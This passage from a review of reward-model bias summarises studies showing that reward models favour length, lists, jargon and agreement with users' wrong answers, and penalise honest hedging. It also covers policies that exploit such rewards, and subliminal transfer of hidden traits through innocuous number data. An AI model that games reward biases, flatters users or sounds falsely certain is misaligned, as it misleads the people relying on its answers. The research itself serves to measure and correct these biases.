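Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a spurious feature formally. Let R be the true quality of an answer to prompt x, and let φ₁ to φ_K be measurable features of the answer, such as its length or politeness. In slightly simplified notation, feature φᵢ is spurious if

E[ R | x, all features ] = E[ R | x, all features except φᵢ ]

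where E is the average over a chosen set of prompts and answers. In other words, once we know the other features, φᵢ tells us nothing more about quality.

Suppose the features are correctness and length, and only correctness affects quality. If long answers are correct more often, length on its own predicts quality. This correlation is spurious because long correct answers are no better than short correct ones.

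The result depends on which features are on the list. A good account of the causes of the First World War is usually longer than a poor one because it covers more causes. If the list doesn't include completeness, length partly stands in for it and counts as relevant. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) similarly splits quality into "desirability", which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which usually grows with it. Part of the link between length and reward is therefore legitimate, but rewarding padding as much as information is a bias.

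### How a shortcut passes the usual test

Suppose a training set has 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct answer is longer in 80 of them. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher will choose the correct answer in 80% of new pairs with the same proportions. If it is tested only on pairs where the correct answer is shorter, its accuracy will be 0%.

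Training encourages this shortcut. If the reward model gives the longer answer a fixed bonus b, its average loss is −0.8 log σ(b) − 0.2 log σ(−b). The loss is lowest when σ(b) = 0.8, or b ≈ 1.39. It falls from 0.69 with no bonus to 0.50, although the model has learned nothing about correctness.

A more capable reward model can have the same weakness and still score well on ordinary pairs. If it recognises the correct answer in 60% of pairs and picks the longer answer in the rest, and the longer answer is correct in 80% of those remaining ordinary pairs, it will score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92%. It will score only 60% on pairs where the correct answer is shorter. Another model that recognises the correct answer in 84% of pairs and guesses evenly in the rest would score 92% on both kinds of pair.

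Tests on pairs that go against the usual pattern can separate style from quality. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built such a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which people's preferences conflicted with style. Five open reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters agreed with people on 20% to 51% of these pairs, averaging 33%, while random scores would give 50%. The selection probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because if style usually goes with quality, votes against it include an unusually large share of careless ones.

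### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the longer one, how accurate the reward models were, and how strongly their scores correlated with length among eight answers to the same prompt. The last two columns show the results after the researchers balanced the data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often.

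| Dataset and source of labels | Longer answer preferred | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (people) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack (upvotes) | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD (AI-generated) | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

A small imbalance in the labels toward longer answers was enough to produce a strong correlation between length and reward. Researchers tracked each pair of answers during training to find out why. For most pairs, the reward models hardly learned to distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. They learned to do so confidently mostly when the preferred answer was longer, and their most confident mistakes also favored the longer answer.

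Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often removed the correlation with length on two datasets, but on WebGPT it left the reward model little better than chance. On RLCD the correlation remained, so balancing doesn't guarantee that a reward model will ignore length.

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five open models, four near the top of RewardBench 2 and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each school mathematics problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average) and with a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often.

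The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this caused the overcorrection. If rewriting the correct answers to be wordy introduced mistakes, part of the penalty would be justified.

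One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and score. These results are compatible because the wordy mathematics answers added no information, while longer natural answers may add some.

### Formatting, jargon and vagueness compared with people's preferences

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models with those of people. GPT-4o rewrote answers to add one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the scores of four reward models based on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.

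The reward models' strongest preference was for list formatting. They chose the version with it 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much, and the models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with most people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

Reward models and people can also have similar overall rates but disagree on individual pairs. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, not far below the roughly 50% expected by chance.

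Some of these preferences can be traced to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, on which all four models had been trained, a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time. Answers with jargon won only 54.4% of the time, which seems too small an imbalance to explain the models' strong preference for jargon. Either the reward models exaggerated the pattern, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, or they got the preference elsewhere, for example from their base models.

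Researchers have also found preferences for other aspects of presentation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct five style biases, including one involving bold text. Fein and colleagues found that the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list affected the scores of all five models, even though reward models score only one answer at a time.

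Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They measured how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. Because these were natural answers, differences in quality could explain part of the correlation.

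### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement over accuracy by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions for which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. The table shows how often the model favoured the suggested answer once it was added.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
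|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. Ai2's model clearly defers to the user, since it abandons the correct answer in more than half of the cases where the user is wrong. DeBERTa's figures are harder to interpret. It had picked the right answer to all of these questions, but it picked that answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it. The extra text alone may have made it less accurate.

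This test measures something different from the flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, because a reward model can give no extra credit for compliments and still score responses highly when they accept a user's factual mistake.

### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one. But all five models significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, as they often preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged correct one.

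Penalising a hedge is sometimes correct, because a direct correct answer is more useful than a hesitant one. The penalty becomes harmful when it outweighs the reward for correctness, because it could then train a policy to sound certain whether or not it is right.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for hidden preferences in 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model. It identified six features that a policy might exploit, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and "quantified uncertainty". Reward models may therefore penalise plain admissions of doubt but reward doubt that looks precise.

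### Scoring every one-word answer

The tests so far only detect preferences that researchers thought to look for or that showed up in a sample of answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment that a language model processes as one unit. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and Gemma 2's has about 256,000.

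Sorting the answers by score reveals preferences that ordinary benchmarks miss. The answers are very short and have almost no formatting, and there is no single correct one, so the ranking mainly reflects the associations that the reward model has learned. The highest-scoring answers matter most because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards them.

Two reward models from the same developer ranked words quite differently. The one based on Gemma 2 put variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the one based on Llama 3.2 put "freedom" above "love". The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words often appear in harmful answers that annotators rejected, so the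 reward models learned to penalise the words themselves.

The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. All ten did so when the question asked for the "best" thing, but only two did after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. When the question asked for the "worst" thing, eight did so after the same adjustment, so the effect isn't only due to common words being more positive.

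The researchers then compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had compared 7,530 things, people and concepts. The rank correlation between people and models was 0.29 on average, so they put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or roughly 78% of pairs. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models' average rank was about 6,600th.

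The website's users were volunteers and didn't answer exactly the same question, so reward models needn't match their ranking. The disagreement between reward models matters more, because developers often treat models with similar benchmark scores as interchangeable.

### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the contrast between "love" and "freedom", using 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "freedom") or communion (such as "love" and "friendship"). Across ten open reward models, those based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those based on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

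The base models already had these leanings before any preference training. To compare two of them, the researchers used the difference in log probability, log π₂(y | x) − log π₁(y | x), as a reward and weighted it by how likely the models were to use the word. With Llama as π₂ and Gemma as π₁, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes.

Differences in preference data could still have caused the gap between the finished reward models. The researchers therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped changing about a third of the way through training and never closed. The base model must have caused the remaining difference, because everything else was the same.

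More training data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. In runs on a second dataset with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, removing most of that difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even then, both models still differed from a reward model based on Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did. These differences probably persist because preference pairs rarely bear on whether freedom is better than love, so training does little to change what the base model already favours.

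Neither leaning is an error in the way that preferring a wrong answer is. The pattern also appears in larger published models, but the controlled experiments used only small reward models and one-word answers, so they don't measure how much it would change a policy's ordinary answers.

### Altering the preference pairs

One remedy is to add pairs that break the link between the feature and winning. In the example of 100 pairs, adding 60 in which the correct answer is shorter would mean that the longer answer wins in 80 of 160, so length alone would no longer predict which answer wins.

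Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their five features. They found training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the preferred answer as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

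These increases show a weakness of the method, which always puts the feature in the losing answer. The new pairs therefore teach the reward model to penalise the feature, even if people like it and the model's original preference was about right. In the example, adding more than 60 pairs would likewise make length count against an answer. The test also used the same kind of GPT-4o rewrites as training, so the gains may be smaller on natural answers.

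### Separating relevant from irrelevant features

Another approach changes the reward model's structure. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, call their version CausalRM. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, as in an ordinary reward model.
2. An encoder converts this list into two shorter ones, one meant for features that determine quality and the other for everything else.
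3. The final layer calculates the reward from the "quality" list alone. A penalty limits how much information this list can carry.
4. A second predictor tries to work out which answer people preferred from the "everything else" list. Training rewards the encoder for making this impossible.
5. A decoder must reconstruct the original numbers from both lists together, which stops the encoder from simply discarding information.

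CausalRM predicted preferences correctly on 70.1% of mathematics pairs and 72.3% of dialogue pairs, compared with 67.9% and 70.6% for a standard reward model. On datasets unlike the training data, its accuracy was 85.6% and 62.3%, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for the standard model. Policies trained with CausalRM also solved more mathematics problems (74.0% compared with 67.8%).

To test robustness, the researchers planted a spurious feature by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared at random. Compared with training on clean data, the standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

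The training objective doesn't fully explain this success. The preference labels don't identify which features determine quality. Because the planted phrase helps predict the winner, step 4 should push it out of the "everything else" list, and keeping it in the "quality" list would help prediction. The limit on information in step 3 may remove the phrase, but if so, it could also remove subtle signs of quality.

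Yang and colleagues describe the planted phrase as a test of sycophancy, but an opening phrase is much simpler than agreement with a user's false claim. They tested the effect of length only on mathematics, where CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with it. Longer open-ended answers often contain more useful detail, so a reward that doesn't vary with length would not necessarily be correct for them.

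### Subtracting a feature's contribution

A cheaper remedy corrects the scores of a finished reward model:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − g × φ(x, y)

Here φ is the feature and g is how much the reward rises with it, estimated by regression. Suppose two equally good answers have 200 and 400 words and score 1.0 and 1.4. If the regression gives 0.2 points per 100 words, the correction subtracts 0.4 and 0.8, and both answers end up with 0.6. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses a local regression, so the effect of length can differ between short and long answers. The method needs answers and their scores, but no new preference labels. But if longer answers in the sample are also more complete, a regression on length alone will also subtract part of the reward for completeness.

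Fein and colleagues subtract the feature inside the model instead. They average the reward model's final activations for wordy correct answers and for short correct answers, and take the difference as the direction p for wordiness, scaled to length 1. For each new answer with activations h, they calculate

h′ = h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The last layer then computes the reward from h′. In the DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models changed only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

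The method also reduced the penalty for hedging, but it failed for agreement with the user. Whenever it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. Removing a preference for stated confidence raised the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preferences had been more informative beforehand, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13.

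BiasReducer, the method from Liu and colleagues' September 2026 paper, is designed to choose the right corrections automatically. It learns directions for seven features, including length, formatting and confidence, and reduces the last layer's weights along them. The strength of each correction depends on how much it lowers accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. For a new dataset, the method corrects the features that affect the scores most. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models on three tests of bias.

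| Test | Original | Retrained on altered pairs | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

The reward models improve most on pairs where people's preferences conflict with style, but they only reach chance accuracy there. A model that always preferred the plainer answer would do very well on these pairs, so the improvement can't show whether the correction removed a bias or partly replaced it with the opposite one.

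In a small training experiment, a policy trained with a corrected reward model wrote answers averaging 285 words instead of 331, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.5 out of 10 instead of 4.3. A second policy also wrote shorter answers, with the same quality. Such checks on trained policies are important because a correction can shift a bias to another feature without tests on a fixed set of answers detecting it, as Lamparth and colleagues prove.

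## Training experiments with AI preferences and AI-written answers

A biased judge or reward model does lasting harm only if the policy trained on its output learns the bias. To test whether this happens, researchers compare models trained on AI-generated labels or text with models trained on other data.

### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made an early direct comparison of human and AI preference labels. They trained the smallest version of PaLM 2 on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L, which compared each pair of answers in both orders. People then ranked the finished policies' answers, so the evaluation doesn't depend on an AI judge. The baseline is the same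 model before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

On the third task, people rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. AI labels also worked when the labeller was no larger than the policy. In that case, the policy's summaries beat the baseline's 68% of the time.

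Equal win rates don't mean the two policies learned the same things, since each could have faults the other lacks. Both also wrote longer answers than the baseline, but they still beat it after the researchers adjusted for length.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, raised a different objection, that much of the apparent gain from RLAIF came from a weak starting point. In popular open recipes of the time, a model first imitated answers by GPT-3.5 and then learned from the preferences of the stronger GPT-4. The researchers gave several base models the same prompts and compared three kinds of training:

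- With GPT-3.5's answers for imitation and GPT-4's preferences for DPO, win rates mostly rose by more than ten percentage points over imitation of GPT-3.5 alone.
- With GPT-4's answers for imitation and no preference training, the models did as well or better.
- With GPT-4 supplying both the answers and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing.

Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. A likely reason is that preference training can only promote answers that appear in the pairs. If a weak policy's answers are mostly mediocre, it learns from the labels to prefer the best of them, while imitation trains it directly on good answers.

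The objection is about whether the preference stage is worthwhile. It doesn't affect Lee and colleagues' main comparison, because their RLAIF and RLHF policies started from the same model. Sharma and colleagues also relied on AI evaluation, and the same model supplied the preferences and judged the results.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels may not be enough to correct the AI labels. Lee and colleagues combined human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone. Xia, Xia and colleagues argue in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (revised December 2026) that simple mixing does not in general remove the AI judge's bias.

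Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and an AI judge chooses it 70% of the time. In a pool of 90,000 AI labels and 10,000 human ones, the longer answer is chosen in 68% of such pairs.

The researchers use the human labels to measure the bias instead. The judge also labels the 10,000 pairs that people labelled, and the researchers calculate the DPO loss on those pairs twice, once with each set of labels. They then subtract the difference from the loss on the AI-labelled pairs. In the example, the judge's 20-point excess would show up in the 10,000 pairs, and subtracting it would bring 70% back to about 50%. With only 100 human labels, the estimate could easily be off by ten points.

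If the human-labelled answers came from another model, the method also reweights them to resemble the AI-labelled ones. It did better than simple mixtures in tests on film-review-style sentiment, summaries and dialogue, although a model supplied the "human" labels where real ones were unavailable.

### Preference leakage

AI-written answers can also distort the evaluation of the models that learn from them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied judges related to the model that wrote a student model's training data (the generator). It distinguishes three relations: the generator and the judge are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

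In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate student on each set of answers, starting from base models that had no earlier instruction training. They then compared the students in pairs, with the teachers as judges. For teachers i and j, the leakage score is

score = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

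WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to i's student, and AVG(i, j) is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 45%. With no ties, Gemini's student gets 55% from Gemini and 40% from GPT-4o. The two terms are 7.5 / 52.5 and 7.5 / 47.5, and the score is 15%. For students of similar quality, the score is roughly the percentage-point gap between the win rates the two judges give the same student.

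The table shows averages over two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both of the large effects involve Gemini. The score measures how much two judges disagree, so it can't identify which one is biased. Two judges with similar preferences will also score near zero, even if both are biased against other models' students. GPT-4o and Llama may favor the same kind of answer.

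Li and colleagues found firmer evidence of error in a separate test with human labels. They collected pairs of answers in which one came from a model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, that was trained on GPT-family output. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 points. Warning the judge in the prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

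For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the effect was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the student. When a first student wrote the training data for a second one, the original teachers still favoured the second student, with scores of 19.3% to 22.3%. The score was 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when they were older relatives, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The score also rose steadily with the share of one teacher's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold.

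The leakage score was much lower when the teachers only labelled pairs for DPO (5.2%) than when the students imitated their answers (23.6%). Sharma and colleagues compared imitation of GPT-4's answers with DPO on its preferences, using GPT-4 as the judge. Part of the advantage they found for imitation may therefore have come from leakage, although their study can't show how much.

Preference leakage is harder to spot than direct self-preference because the judge's own answers never appear in the comparison. An evaluator can stop a judge from grading itself, but often can't tell which models were trained on the judge's answers, because companies rarely disclose which models wrote their training data. The judges mostly could not identify these "student" models either. Given two answers, GPT-4o picked out the one from its student 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Yet a small trained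 classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The classifier and the judges probably respond in large part to visible style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had nearly the same effect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

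Some traits can pass to a student through text that shows no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues introduced this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
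4. The student trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5 7B, but largely only when teacher and student had the same base model. Their explanation starts from shared weights. Suppose a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this movement with the teacher's change is

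Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the training text is unrelated to cats. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because Δ describes a change to another model's weights.

Later work shows that shared weights help greatly but aren't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small open models that differ in only one respect, such as their random starting weights. They counted a student as a success if it was more likely than every control student to name the target animal. The controls had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

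| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last column leaves out the unsuccessful runs, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, from November 2026, found a similar contrast in larger models. After training on a million sequences of numbers written by Qwen2.5 7B, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama 3.1 8B student did so in a few percent.

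The numbers do contain a trace of the trait, but a reader would not notice it. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then made new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion.

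It is less certain how easily the effect would arise in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and learning a compact correction to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all of a small Pythia model's weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% before training.

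Skills can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered general instructions, and a student with the same base model trained on its answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose to 59.8% in the best set-up, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, did not improve, although it could learn the task from direct training.

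Researchers planted nearly all of these traits deliberately. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that naturally arising biases may transfer differently. Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain much of the preference leakage in Li and colleagues' experiments, because the students and teachers had different base models.

### Model collapse

If models train on earlier models' text over many generations, errors can accumulate even without a biased judge. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears first, and in the extreme case the model produces nearly the same thing every time.

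Suppose one in 100 training sentences uses a rare expression. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 100 new sentences, which become the next model's only training data. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if that happens, no later model can recover it. The expression may also appear two or three times by luck and become more common for a while, so its average frequency across many repeated experiments stays at 1%. But the chance that it has disappeared grows to about 53% after two generations and more than 80% after ten.

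No step in this example favours one expression over another. Each generation starts from the previous one's errors, so random errors build up instead of averaging out as they usually do over a large sample.

The researchers tested the process on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, using Wikipedia articles. The first model trained on the real articles, and each later model trained on text generated by the one before it. Perplexity on real text started at 34 and worsened by 20 to 28 points over the generations. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, perplexity worsened only slightly.

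The researchers generated text with beam search, which may have increased the damage. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it tends to leave out rare expressions even when the model has learned their frequencies correctly.

### Adding generated data instead of replacing real data

Developers seldom throw away their old data, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how keeping it affects language models trained on text from earlier models. They trained successive generations of models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation when newly generated text replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the new text was added to it.

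Dataset size alone did not explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the data each time but generated enough to match the size of the accumulated set, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a linear regression fits some data, generates new data with fresh noise, and fits again. If the first fit has an expected squared error of E, the error after n rounds is

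- with replacement: E × n
- with accumulation: at most E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64 E

In round n, the new data make up 1/n of the accumulated set, so their noise shifts the fit by about 1/n as much as it would if they replaced the old data. This adds about E/n² to the squared error, where E is the error after the first round. After ten rounds, the error is 10 E with replacement and at most 1.55 E with accumulation.

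*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this result. It proves, also for simple models, that mixing real and generated data does not generally prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. The conflict is partly about how "collapse" is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for an error that keeps growing, while others use it for any lasting loss compared with real data, as the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out. An error that levels off at 1.64 E counts as collapse only in the second sense.

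The assumptions differ as well. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed, so generated examples replace real ones, and it allows generated data to differ consistently from real data. The accumulation result covers errors from random noise. If a model always writes longer answers than people, adding its text to the pool each year makes the average answer longer, and keeping the old human data only slows the change.

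### From small students to large models

Most of these experiments use student models far smaller than commercial ones. With small models, researchers can repeat a run thousands of times or change only the starting weights, which would be too expensive with a large model. They can therefore establish that an effect exists and what causes it, but the results are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in other settings.

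Whether larger models are affected more or less varies between studies. The smallest student models that Li and colleagues tested showed the most preference leakage, perhaps because they learned little besides formatting and style. In *Strong Model Collapse*, however, larger models were generally harmed more when generated data differed substantially from real data. Sharma and colleagues found that base models also differ in how much they gain from AI preferences. Swapping the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B changed each model's win rate by less than three points, and the gap between the models remained above 20 points.

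The tests of repeated training also leave out much of what companies do, such as filtering generated text, checking answers with programs and buying new human data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated even the "real" stories in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, so it did not start from human writing.

### Models that grade their own training data

In a self-rewarding loop, one model writes answers, scores them and learns from its own scores. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO, and the model trained on these pairs repeated the process.

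| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model improved as a judge without new human labels, which suggests that it learned something useful from the loop. But its answers more than doubled in length, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the higher win rates. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and agreed that later models were better. This doesn't rule out an effect of length, because people can also favour longer answers.

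*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran a similar loop with smaller models and measured win rates corrected for length. The win rate for a Llama 3 8B model rose from 20.3% in the first round to 21.8% in the second, then fell to 16.9% in the third. For Zephyr 7B, it fell in both later rounds. Both loops reused the same prompts each round, which may have contributed.

Training loops can also reinforce confident mistakes. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, studied methods that have a model answer a question several times and reward the answers that agree with the majority. Suppose five of eight attempts at a sum give 12, two give the correct 15, and one gives 9. The 12s get full reward and the 15s get nothing, so 12 becomes more common in the next round. In controlled tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding wrong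 answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Pooling answers from several different models reduced the problem, and the trained model came within 3.6% of one trained with known answers.

Early gains don't guarantee that a self-training loop is stable. In one run described in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B trained on its own attempts at programming problems. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

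### Whether traits grow from round to round

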